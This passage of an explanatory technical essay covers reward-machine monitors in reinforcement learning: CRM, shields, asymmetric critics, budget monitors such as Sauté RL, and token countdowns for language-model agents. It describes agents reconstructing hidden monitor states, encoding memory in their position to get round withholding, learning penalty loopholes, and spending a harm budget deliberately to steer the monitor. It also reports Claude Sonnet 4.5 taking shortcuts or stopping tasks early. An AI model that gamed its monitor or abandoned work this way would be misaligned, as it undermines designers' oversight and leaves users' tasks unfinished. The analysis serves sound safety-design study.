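The search in step 2 is designed to predict events and ignores rewards. It can therefore miss a hidden monitor that changes the agent's penalties without changing what can happen next. If the same events can follow whether the robot is clean or contaminated, a machine that separates the two states predicts no better than one that doesn't. To make the search separate them, the designer would have to include the penalty among the detected facts. The method also needs reliable detectors, since the researchers leave open how to handle noisy ones.

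Abate and colleagues start from the POMDP itself. Their agent sees world states, detected facts and rewards, and it needs an upper limit on the number of automaton states. It first explores at random to estimate the world's transitions. It then estimates the whole product of world and automaton with an algorithm for hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose states can't be seen directly. Finally, it extracts the automaton by merging states. Because the automaton is deterministic, two transitions that leave the same pair of world and automaton states with the same facts must lead to the same automaton state.

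The experiments went up to five-by-five grids and automata with five states. At the largest size, the last stage took less than half a second, and nearly all the work was in estimating the product. An older algorithm had not found a five-state automaton on a three-by-three grid after 150,000 seconds (almost 42 hours). These are still tiny environments, and exploration has to complete the task by chance fairly often. Abate and colleagues chose episodes long enough for a randomly acting agent to succeed in 20 to 50% of them.

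They also prove that experience may not be enough to identify the automaton. Suppose a robot can't leave the washroom without crossing a particular mat. Nothing it does in that building can reveal whether the rule requires it to cross the mat or to wash. Both versions of the rule predict every reward correctly there, so a wrong guess does no harm until someone moves the mat.

### How close memory comes to the true state

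In a recent benchmark, Tao and colleagues tested three memory-based methods, two with recurrent networks and one with a transformer, on mazes, games and simulated robots. All three did better than agents with no memory and worse than agents that received more of the state. They selected the tasks because this gap existed, so the result doesn't show how common the gap is. In some simulated walking tasks that they examined first, recurrent agents with incomplete observations beat memoryless agents that saw everything, which suggests that the type of network mattered more there than the missing information.

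Wang, He and colleagues (2025) control for this in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* by giving the same memory-equipped agent two versions of each game. One shows the true state, and the other hides a part that the agent can recover from past observations. The difference in score, which they call the observability gap, therefore measures only how well the agent reconstructs what it can't see. This corresponds to hiding a monitor's state from an agent that sees all the events.

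One study tested seven kinds of memory on ten games. With hidden information, agents using two of these memories earned almost the same average score, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first memory reconstructed the state better, with an observability gap 0.090 smaller than the second's. But when nothing was hidden, adding it lowered the agent's score by about 0.091 more than adding the second did. All seven memories lowered the score in this way, probably because they make training harder. Showing an agent the monitor state can therefore help both by providing the exact state and by removing the need for a memory.

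Reconstructed states are also fragile. When Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past observation or shuffled the first few, some agents acted differently long afterwards. An agent that keeps its own version of the monitor state could lose track of the real state in the same way. An informed agent receives the real state at every step, so that part of its input can't carry over old mistakes.

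The rewards may also discourage the agent from learning to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested five kinds of memory in a game where the agent has to find an invisible path. Each wrong step sends it back to the start, so it must remember what it has tried. The agents succeeded in 14 to 20% of attempts, against 6% without memory. An extra reward for exploring raised the two best to 56% and 63% but hardly helped the two most traditional recurrent networks. Subtracting 1/128 of a point for each wrong step instead reduced all five success rates to zero, although the best possible policy was still the same. Adding the exploration reward undid this damage.

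A monitor's penalties could have a similar effect. At p = 0.5, a delivery robot that has not yet learned to use its memory earns 6 by always washing and −5 on average by going straight in. It may settle on always washing, as a robot that couldn't remember its route might, before it discovers that going straight in is safe whenever it came directly.

### Can a designer keep a capable agent uninformed?

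Hiding the monitor state doesn't achieve much if the agent sees the events and has a memory, even an untrained one. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) kept recurrent networks at random settings and trained only the parts of the agent that read from them. These agents could recall inputs from hundreds of steps earlier, and on most tasks they did about as well as agents with fully trained networks. Earlier agents of this type had failed at counting tasks, so some monitor states are harder to recover than others. But a random network can hold a usable record of whether the robot recently crossed the store.

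Removing the network's memory may not help, because the agent can store information in the world. A robot could keep to the left side of the corridor after crossing the store and to the right side otherwise, then use its current position to decide whether to wash. Training can reinforce this behavior without anyone programming it, because a robot that happens to do it gets more reward.

Other agents' behaviour can also reveal the rule. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents a method that infers a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, without access to the rewards or the machine's state. Similarly, an uninformed robot that watches informed ones enter the washroom after crossing the store, and only then, has a good indication of what the rule requires.

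The agent's reconstruction of the monitor will still be incomplete. Abate and colleagues show that even an agent that sees the automaton's states can learn only the part it can reach in its environment. In practice, it will learn best the parts it visits often in training. A robot that has rarely broken the rule will have learned little about how the monitor treats it after a violation. Withholding the state and the transition table can keep such details from the agent, although the agent may still know whether it is contaminated.

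To keep the agent from knowing even that, a designer would have to withhold the events, any reliable clues to them, and, after training, the rewards. This is feasible when the monitor has its own sensors, as a restraining bolt does. But the agent then has no other way to work out the monitor's state, so it suffers the full loss from not being told.

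## How much faster an agent learns when it sees the monitor state

An agent that could eventually infer the monitor state may still learn faster if it receives the state from the start. How much faster depends on what other information about the monitor the learning method can use. Some methods need only the current symbol, while others also need the automaton's structure or its full transition and reward tables.

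### Learning from the symbol alone

The simplest method applies a standard algorithm, such as Q-learning, to the product MDP. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate V(s, q, a) of the total reward it will earn if it takes action a in the pair (s, q) and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards

reward + γ × (the highest V(s′, q′, a′) over all next actions a′).

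Suppose the delivery robot starts with all its estimates at 0 and α = 0.5. If it enters the kitchen while contaminated, the run ends with a total of −20, and its estimate for entering from (corridor, contaminated) drops to −10. A second breach lowers it to −15. Neither breach changes the estimate for entering from (corridor, clean).

An uninformed robot has one estimate for entering from the corridor, which clean runs pull towards 10 and contaminated runs pull towards −20. The informed robot has a separate estimate for each case, and each settles on a fixed value. But it has more estimates to learn, especially if the monitor combines several rules, and nothing it learns while clean carries over once it is contaminated. Seeing the symbol could therefore slow learning at first, unless the method shares experience between monitor states.

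In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues use this method as a baseline to compare with several other methods that also exploit the automaton. They see little reason to hide the reward function's structure from a learner, since a programmer has to write the function anyway.

### Extra rewards from the automaton's structure

When a reward comes only at the end of a long task, an agent that explores at random may rarely find it. Reward shaping adds small rewards along the way. By a theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, the best policies stay the same if the extra reward for each step has the form

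γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state and is 0 at the end of a run. Over a whole run the potentials in between cancel, so the discounted extras always add up to −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the automaton. They treat the automaton as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any event happen at will, calculate the best discounted total reward from each monitor state, and use minus that total as the potential. One of their tasks gives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on a decoration. With γ = 0.9, the best total is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. The agent then gets an extra 0.09 for each step before it collects the coffee, nothing extra for collecting it, and 0.1 for each step while it carries it. Breaking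 a decoration ends the run and brings an extra 0.9 if the agent doesn't yet have the coffee, or 1 if it does. An agent that walks around instead gets the same discounted total over many steps, so only the reward for delivering the coffee makes one run better than another.

This method doesn't help the delivery robot. The monitor only issues penalties, and the robot can avoid them from every monitor state, so the best total and the potential are both 0 in every state. The reward of 10 for delivery doesn't change the potential because it comes from the world's reward function, which the method doesn't use.

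Whoever computes the extra rewards has to know the automaton and its current state, but the agent doesn't, because it receives only the rewards. A designer can therefore also shape the rewards of an agent that can't see the monitor state. The extra rewards add up to the same total on every run, so they don't change which of that agent's policies is best.

### Learning about every monitor state at once

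Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), the method from Alechina and Logan's slides, reuses each real step for every monitor state. It needs the complete transition and reward tables as well as the detected events. Suppose the delivery robot is clean and goes from the corridor into the kitchen. The detector reports *kitchen*, and CRM looks up the next monitor state and reward that this event would have produced from each monitor state.

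| Monitor state before the step | Next monitor state | World's reward | Monitor's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (what happened) | clean | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| contaminated (generated) | violated | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| violated (generated) | violated | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot then updates three estimates instead of one. This is valid because the monitor doesn't affect how the robot moves. The chance of getting from the corridor to the kitchen is the same in every monitor state, so one real step is a fair sample for all of them. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that its current policy wouldn't have chosen, which Q-learning can do. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

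The generated experiences are misleading if the world behaves differently in different monitor states. If chemical residue made the robot's wheels slip, a step it took while clean would be a poor guide to the same step taken while contaminated. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with automata whose states also determine how the world behaves. In that setting, CRM may share a step only among automaton states with the same transition probabilities. An agent that misjudges which phase the world is in updates its estimates with samples from the wrong distribution.

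A restraining bolt can cause the same problem at the party where one guest orders five drinks, if the monitor has an extra state that records an earlier breach. Any guest with a recorded breach is a minor, so serving them another beer is worth −20. But whenever the robot serves beer to an adult, CRM generates an experience in which serving beer after a breach earns 10. If the robot tries beer equally often on everyone, it will estimate the value of serving beer after a breach at about 7, prefer it to juice, which is worth 6, and keep serving beer to a guest who is certainly a minor.

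Where CRM is valid, it teaches the agent the rewards in monitor states it has never visited. This can make training safer, because the agent doesn't have to break a rule to discover the penalty. From one harmless delivery, for example, the delivery robot learns that the same step would have brought a penalty of 30 if it had been contaminated. But the last row of the table also exposes a loophole, which is that the monitor penalises only the first breach. A robot trained with CRM can learn this without ever breaking the rule, whereas an ordinary learner would have to break it at least once. The designer of a robot trained with CRM should therefore assume that it knows the reward in every row of the monitor's table.

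*Do It for HER* (2026) extends CRM by combining it with hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating whatever it reached as the goal. *About Time* (2025) extends CRM to monitors that contain clocks, generating experiences that vary the clock readings instead of the automaton state. This raised rewards and shortened episodes in two small grid worlds.

### What the early experiments measured

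Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM in four simulated domains against the baseline that learns from the symbol alone. The times in the table are for learning a single task.

| Domain | Runs | Baseline's training time | CRM's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid with coffee, mail and decorations | 60 | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, making objects from materials | 60 | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
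| Water world, touching moving balls in a set order | 20 | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot that shuttles between two points | 20 | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours |

CRM did better than the baseline in every domain for the same number of environment steps. It quickly learned to perform all four office tasks optimally, and the gap was much larger in the Minecraft-like world, where rewards were rarer. The HalfCheetah robot completed nine laps on average with CRM, while the baseline was still no better than chance after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

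CRM needs more computation because it makes one update for each monitor state at every real step. When the agent learned all ten Minecraft tasks together, CRM took 49 minutes and the baseline took 1.3 minutes. The extra computation matters less when steps in the environment are harder to obtain than computing time, as they usually are for a physical robot.

CRM helps little when nothing the agent does at one stage would have counted at another. In a second HalfCheetah task, the robot had to pass five points in a row and earned its reward only at the last. With CRM, it reached the last point in only some runs. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each move between monitor states, did best. But in the shuttle task, the robot completed only six laps with the same method. Each policy drove it at full speed to the next point without slowing for the turn.

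Every method in these experiments, including the baseline, received the monitor state, so the results show what an agent gains from the monitor's tables, not what it gains from seeing the state.

### Separating a visible state from denser rewards

Many later gains in learning speed come from monitors that give rewards more often. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested the same learning methods with three kinds of reward machine on a task of visiting objects on a grid in a set order. The first machine used ordinary true-or-false events. The second added a fixed reward r for each step that brought the agent closer to its target, and the third gave a penalty at every step equal to the agent's current distance from the target. The agents learned markedly faster with the second and third machines. All of the agents saw the machine's state, so the more frequent rewards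 must account for the difference.

Unlike potential-based shaping, a fixed reward r for getting closer can change which policy is best. If there are suitable targets in two opposite corners, every move brings the agent closer to one of them. It could walk back and forth forever and collect r at each step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). If the reward for arriving is R, the designer has to keep r below R(1 − γ) to prevent this, or below 0.1 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

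Adalat and Belardinelli compared their quantitative monitors with true-or-false ones in twelve standard environments. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the true-or-false monitor reports only whether the pole is within a set angle, while the quantitative one rates it from 0 at the limit to 1 when upright. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training, so the figures reflect both speed and final skill. The agent completed more with the quantitative monitor in eleven of the twelve environments. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, it completed 95% with the quantitative monitor and 5% with the true-or-false one, and in Pendulum 72% and 45%. In most of the grid worlds the difference was less than two percentage points, and in Frozen Lake the agent did better with the true-or-false monitor, at 62% against 59%. In nine environments,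 the agent did better with the environment's own hand-written rewards than with either monitor.

This comparison also changes how much of the monitor the agent sees. A quantitative monitor stores running values, such as the pole's worst score so far, in registers. Adalat and Belardinelli include the monitor's states in the product MDP but not these registers, and the states advance the same way whatever the agent does. An agent that sees only the current environment and monitor states therefore can't tell how badly the pole wobbled earlier, although its reward depends on this. Under this definition, the agents with denser rewards did better while seeing less of the monitor's memory.

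*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, by Camacho, Varley and colleagues, provides the clearest test of how seeing the state affects learning. They trained a simulated robot arm to place three coloured blocks in their proper slots, and separately varied whether the agent saw the reward machine's state and whether it received shaped rewards. With both, the agent learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps. With shaped rewards alone, it needed 10,000 steps to learn an acceptable one, so adding the state made learning about five times faster. With the state alone and a reward only at the end, it never learned a good policy.

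The gain is surprising because the camera image already showed which blocks were in place, so the state added no information. The state helped because the network had trouble extracting the stage of the task from the image. Results from a simpler task, stacking one red block on another, support this explanation. When both blocks are on the table, the robot should pick one up, and the true value of the best "pick" is 0.147 higher than that of the best "place". The agent that saw the state estimated this difference at 0.131. The agent with shaped rewards alone estimated it at 0.017, so it sometimes chose the wrong action. When the researchers made one block larger than the other, the agent without the state learned the task too.

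*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, studies a situation closer to the delivery robot's, in which the current observation isn't enough to determine the state. Agents moved through six partly observable grid worlds. Some also received the set of states the world could still be in, given everything observed so far, which plays much the same role as a monitor state. The rewards were the same either way. In one world, agents without the set took about 2,000 episodes to learn what agents with it learned quickly, but in others the set made less difference. Denser rewards, tested separately, sped up early learning and sometimes lowered final performance.

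### Showing the state only during training

A designer may want the faster learning without letting the deployed agent see the monitor state. Actor-critic methods allow this because they train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward to judge the actor's choices. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can receive the monitor state while the actor never does. This is called asymmetric training.

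Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that it doesn't bias the actor's updates. Let h be the history the actor has observed and i the critic's extra signal. For every h, the critic's values average out to the ordinary value:

E[ V(h, i, a) | h ] = V(h, a).

Since the actor's choice depends only on its history h, its expected update is the same with or without the signal. This holds for any signal that depends on the current state of the process, which in the product MDP includes the monitor state. The critic must also see h, because giving it the state alone, as an earlier design did, can bias the updates.

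Suppose the delivery robot passes through the chemical store on half of its runs and the actor has no memory of the route. The true total for going straight in is either 10 or −20, so a critic without the monitor state values it at −5 and is off by 15 on every run. A critic that sees the monitor state is exact each time, which makes the actor's updates less noisy. But its values still average −5, so the actor still learns to wash on every run and earns 6, whereas a robot that sees the monitor state earns 8. Asymmetric training can help an agent reach the best uninformed policy sooner, but it can't improve on that policy.

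Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, work out where the gain comes from. They bound the error of an uninformed critic by a sum of four terms:

error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias.

The first term shrinks with training, and the next two come from the estimator's simplified form and from how the method samples experience. The last term, the aliasing error, disappears if the critic sees the full state, but training the critic longer doesn't reduce it. It depends on the difference between what can be inferred about the current state from the whole history and what can be inferred from the agent's memory. The forgetful delivery robot's whole history shows whether the robot is contaminated, while its current input implies only a 50% chance, a difference of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

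The aliasing error measures what the agent has forgotten, so it is zero for facts that never reached the agent. If a restraining bolt reads its own sensors and the agent's history contains no clue to the result, history and memory are equally uninformative about it, and this theory predicts no gain from informing the critic. Informing the critic may still help because its targets vary less, but the bounds of Lambrechts and colleagues don't cover variance. They also find that it can make another error term larger, because the actor has to fit judgements that depend on something it can't see. Their analysis assumes linear estimators and a fixed rule for updating the agent's memory, so it applies only loosely to the neural networks in common use.

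The benefit varies by task. Ebi and colleagues ran twelve benchmarks 20 times each. The informed critic learned faster and more steadily than an ordinary one in the navigation tasks, and in a cart-balancing task the ordinary method failed to converge within two million steps. But the ordinary critic did best in a simple memory task. More information was not always better. In one artificial environment, two of five features determined most of the reward. A critic that saw those two in addition to the actor's own inputs raised the total reward over training by 16% compared with an ordinary critic, and one that saw all five raised it by 12%, though results varied between runs by about as much as these gains. A monitor state is a promising signal to give the critic because the monitor's rewards depend on it directly.

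The critic can even use information that arrives too late for the actor. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) applies the approach to agents with delayed observations.

If the actor can infer the monitor state from its memory of events, a more accurate critic may help it learn to do so sooner, which would defeat the purpose of withholding the state.

### Letting a shield use the state

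A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. The shield can use the monitor state so that the policy doesn't have to. In the corridor, a shield for the delivery robot would block the kitchen door whenever the monitor state is contaminated. A robot that goes in when it can and washes when it can't would then earn 10 − 4p, as much as the informed robot, without receiving the symbol. It would still get some information about the monitor state, because it can infer from the blocked door that it is contaminated.

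The shield of Carr and colleagues works without access to the exact state, so it tracks the set of states the agent could be in. It permits an action only if, whatever happens next, the agent will still have a way to avoid every forbidden state and reach its goal. To compute this, the designer needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. If the model omits a possible transition, the shield may permit an unsafe action.

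Tracking a set of possible states also makes a shield cautious. If it couldn't tell whether the delivery robot had crossed the store, it would block the door until the robot had washed, even if the chance of contamination were only 1%. A shield doesn't guide an agent to its goal either. In one grid world, an agent choosing actions at random reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one. In other environments, a shield sped up learning considerably because agents no longer spent most of their episodes crashing.

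Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent can do without its shield after training. They switched it off after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes or applied it less and less often. The table gives the number of violations, counting at most one per episode, averaged over the six worlds.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
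| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| faded out | 27 | 5 |

Agents that suddenly lost the shield had never experienced the consequences of the actions it blocked. Fading the shield out exposed other agents to a few penalties while it still prevented most accidents, and they learned to avoid those actions themselves.

In the reward curves for this comparison, however, the agents saw the set of possible states throughout. Carr and colleagues point out that a policy trained with that input can't run without it. Their results therefore show that an agent with this input can learn to do without a shield, but this doesn't help a designer who wants to hide the state. A delivery robot with neither the monitor state nor a memory would learn from its shield to enter the kitchen whenever the door was open. Without the shield, the door would always be open, and the robot would break the rule every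 time it came through the store.

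## Monitors that count down a budget

Some rules limit a total instead of forbidding an event. A designer may allow a robot a few scrapes per shift, or a language model a certain number of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per task. The monitor for such a rule stores the remaining budget and lowers it as the agent uses it up. A limit of three scrapes needs only five monitor states: three left, two, one, none, and limit exceeded. If the harm can take any value, there are infinitely many monitor states, but the product construction still pairs the world state s with the remaining budget z to give (s, z).

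### How Sauté RL works

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use this construction to keep learning agents within a safety limit. Each action has a safety cost l(s, a), which is never negative, and the total over a run must not exceed a budget d. The monitor starts at z₀ = d and updates after every step:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − l(s_t, a_t)) / γ_l

The factor γ_l discounts later harm. It is 1 in the experiments, so the monitor subtracts the harm at each step from the budget. If it were 0.9, an agent with a budget of 10 that did 1 unit of harm would still have (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 left, because later harm would count for less.

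While z is at least 0, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once z falls below 0, the agent receives a fixed penalty n at every step, whatever it does. An overspent budget never recovers, so the penalty continues until the run ends. This closes the loophole in the delivery robot's monitor, which penalises only the first breach.

In the ideal version, n is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this version has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one and earns as much as any other policy that does so. If bad luck alone could exhaust the budget, every policy has an infinite expected penalty and the result doesn't apply.

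In practice, training needs a finite n. For any finite n, some optimal policy depends only on s and z, and its value approaches the ideal one as n grows. An agent trained with a particular n may still exceed its budget, and the method doesn't prevent overspending during training.

### What the agents did with the number

Many earlier methods limit only the average cost. An agent can meet an average limit of 40 by incurring a cost of 10 on half its runs and 70 on the rest. Similarly, when Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum, two methods that limit the average produced policies that were careful from some starting positions and careless from others.

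Sauté RL was also tested on a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum, in combination with three standard learning algorithms. Each combination was trained five times, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 runs. Every Sauté run stayed within the budget, while the methods that limit the average cost exceeded it on some runs. There were a few violations in a harder task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal next to an unsafe area. With a budget of 20, the Sauté agent's average cost during training was 0.19, compared with 19.21 for a standard method that limits the average. The Sauté agent earned slightly less reward, 2.77 against 2.96.

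Because the budget is the starting value of z, a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60. An agent that couldn't see z couldn't directly tell that its budget had changed.

Sootla and colleagues also hid z from the agent and left the penalty in place. In the double pendulum task, the agent then caused much less harm but earned much less reward. They suggest that it left part of the budget unused as a precaution. In the single pendulum task, hiding z made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget was about the same at the same point in each run, and the agent had little to learn from seeing it.

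Showing an agent its budget isn't enough without a penalty for exceeding it. In a grid world test from *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the agent performed well and stayed within its limit only when it could see the budget and faced the penalty.

### When no fixed weights produce the required behaviour

A numerical monitor can also track how far the agent has fallen behind on several requirements. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies requirements on long-run averages, such as spending at least a fifth of the time in a certain area. Designers often give each requirement its own reward and add the rewards using fixed weights, but for some problems no choice of weights works.

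Suppose a patrol robot moves between a hall and two rooms, A and B. From the hall it must enter one of the rooms at the next step, and from a room it can stay or return to the hall. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hall, so it should spend a third of its time in each place. The designer gives it 1 point for each step in the hall, *a* points for each step in A and *b* points for each step in B.

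- If a and b are both below 1, the robot returns to the hall at every second step. This leaves half its time for the rooms, which need two thirds.
- If the larger of the two is above 1, the robot stays in that room forever.
- If one is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the robot avoids the room with the lower weight.
- If both are 1, every step earns the same and every policy is equally good. The required behaviour is optimal, but so is never leaving room A.

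Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the weights change and include them in the policy's input. After each period, the monitor updates the weight λᵢ of room i, where cᵢ is the required share of time:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η × (share of the period spent in room i − cᵢ))

With a step size η of 0.5, a period spent entirely in A lowers A's weight by 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3 and raises B's by 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6. Eventually B becomes more valuable and the robot moves there. The sequence of policies it follows meets the requirements, though no single policy in the sequence does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy every requirement with probability one. The main reward, here for time in the hall, falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B now denotes a limit on how far the reward for any one step can be from its required average. The proof assumes that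 some policy could meet all the requirements by some margin, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run averages.

In a larger test, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four areas, and it did so in all 100 runs. Seeing the weights also makes switching faster. In the three-place problem, a policy that could see the weights switched as soon as a weight crossed the threshold, while a method that retrained the policy as the weights changed took about 8,000 more rounds.

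Showing the robot the weights, which are something like the monitor state, is a practical solution but not the only possible one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the robot could meet its requirements by choosing at random, with equal probability, between its two options at every step. That policy needs neither the weights nor a memory, but fixed weights give a learner no reason to prefer it over any other policy. Another solution is to store all the policies from training and draw on them at random, though storing them all is usually impractical. A robot with a memory could also keep its own tally of the time it has spent in each room.

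The method also lets the robot see the monitor state without learning to change it. During training, the robot's actions don't affect the weights. It learns the best policy for each setting of the weights as if that setting were permanent, so it never gains by changing them. A Sauté agent, by contrast, experiences how each action lowers z and learns to take this into account when planning.

### Planning to spend the whole allowance

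An agent that can plan around its allowance may decide to use all of it. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips per shift, and its designer permits three minor bumps against the wall and sets a penalty of 50 for each further bump. On each trip the robot can drive carefully, which earns 10 and causes an accidental bump 1% of the time, or cut a corner, which earns 12 and always causes a bump.

If the robot sees how many bumps it has left, its best plan is to drive carefully until the number of remaining trips equals the number of remaining bumps, then cut the corner on every trip. Waiting keeps bumps available for accidents, and cutting corners at the end uses those that would otherwise be wasted. If the robot knows which trip it is on but doesn't see the count or notice accidental bumps, its best plan is to cut two corners and keep one bump in reserve.

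| Robot | Average bumps per shift | Shifts over the limit | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| always careful | 0.1 | about 2 in a million | 100.0 |
| best plan, count hidden | 2.1 | about 2,700 in a million | 103.9 |
| best plan, count visible | 3.0 | about 2 in a million | 105.9 |

The informed robot breaks the limit no more often than the careful one but causes about 30 times as many bumps. Hiding the count removes only one of the three bumps and makes the robot break the limit far more often. The robot gains from cutting corners even when it can't see the count, because the rule doesn't penalize the first three bumps.

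Whether this is a problem depends on why the designer set the allowance. If the designer regards each bump as a small, known harm, such as a scratch in the paint, that is worth accepting for a faster delivery, then the robot should use its budget where it gains the most. But if the designer permitted three bumps only because accidents happen, deliberate bumps defeat the budget's purpose. In that case the informed robot is steering the monitor, even though the record is accurate and the robot stays within the limit.

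A designer who wants to tolerate some bumps can give a small penalty for each one and keep the large penalty for exceeding the limit. With a small penalty of 3, cutting a corner earns 9 and a careful trip earns 9.97 on average, so the robot drives carefully whether or not it sees the count. The small penalty has to exceed what the robot gains from a deliberate bump, and the designer may not know that gain in advance.

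Sauté RL doesn't penalize harm within the budget either, so its agents have the same incentive wherever harm increases reward. Sootla and colleagues deliberately linked harm and reward in the double pendulum task. Agents there used an average of between 37.6 and 38.4 of their budget of 40 for all six penalty sizes tested. In the navigation task, where the robot could reach its goal without entering the unsafe area, it used almost none of its budget of 20. An agent that sees its budget therefore won't necessarily use it up, but it will when harm brings a reward that it can't get as easily in another way.

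### Countdowns for language-model agents

Developers now use similar displays with language model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that such agents often stopped with much of their budget unused, either because they had an answer that seemed good enough or because they were stuck. To address this, the researchers added a short message after every tool response with the number of calls used and remaining, without training the models to use it.

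| Task and model | Call limit | Success without display | Success with display | Average calls without | Average calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
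| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

In customer service and software repair, the display helped most when the limit was tight, without leading the agents to make more calls. The software agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average without the display, so many runs probably hit the limit before the agent had finished. An agent that saw the display could finish in time. When the limit was generous, the display led agents to make slightly more calls. Without the display, raising the customer service limit from 30 to 50 changed neither the success rate nor the number of calls.

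Besides a number, the display included a short guide at the start to using tools at different budget levels, and repeated reminders to make the best use of resources. The gains may therefore come partly from this advice. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may manage their budgets better without help.

Here the budget limits tool calls, and using all of it can be the right plan. Liu and colleagues also built a larger system that plans its searches and checks its own answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 18.7% of the web research questions correctly when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, and 24.6% when it used the remaining budget for further attempts.

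### Do models with a countdown stop too early?

The best-known reports of early stopping concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, and its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to *Context windows* in Anthropic's developer documentation, the system gives the model the total size of its window at the start and the remaining space after every tool call. Among Anthropic's models, only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 receive this information.

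Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the AI company Cognition had seen Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space in its context window, even with plenty left. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also describes the model wrapping up tasks prematurely as it approached its limit, a behaviour known as "context anxiety". Another Anthropic engineering post reports that summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't solve the problem, so the engineers had to clear the window entirely and hand the work to a fresh agent with notes on what to do next.

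The early stopping was real, but it is less clear that the countdown caused it. The engineers found that the behaviour had largely disappeared in the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5. That model doesn't receive the countdown, which fits the idea that the countdown was the cause, but it also differs from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways. A direct test would run the same model with and without the countdown. Liu and colleagues did this with other models and found that the countdown improved results. Their agents also stopped early without a countdown, so it can't be the only cause of early stopping.

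Anthropic now offers a different countdown, which developers can switch on for most of its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Its *Task budgets* describes a running count of the tokens left for a whole task, including the model's reasoning and the results of its tool calls, so that the model can set priorities and finish in an orderly way. An earlier version of *Task budgets* warned that a model with far too small a budget, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop with a partial result.

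Stopping early is reasonable if the budget is too small, but the displayed budget can be wrong. Some developers resend the whole conversation with every request and also subtract past use from the budget themselves. Anthropic warned that this makes the countdown fall too fast, so the model finishes sooner than it needs to. An agent that couldn't see the countdown wouldn't make this mistake.

The countdown is also advisory. The model may exceed it, for example to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt, so Anthropic recommends combining it with a separate hard limit on the length of each response. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a hard limit on spending. Once a session's cost reaches that limit, the platform pauses the session after the current request finishes. Because these limits hold even if the model exceeds its countdown, a developer can decide whether to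 show the countdown based only on how it affects the work.

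## What people can check when the agent uses a visible monitor state

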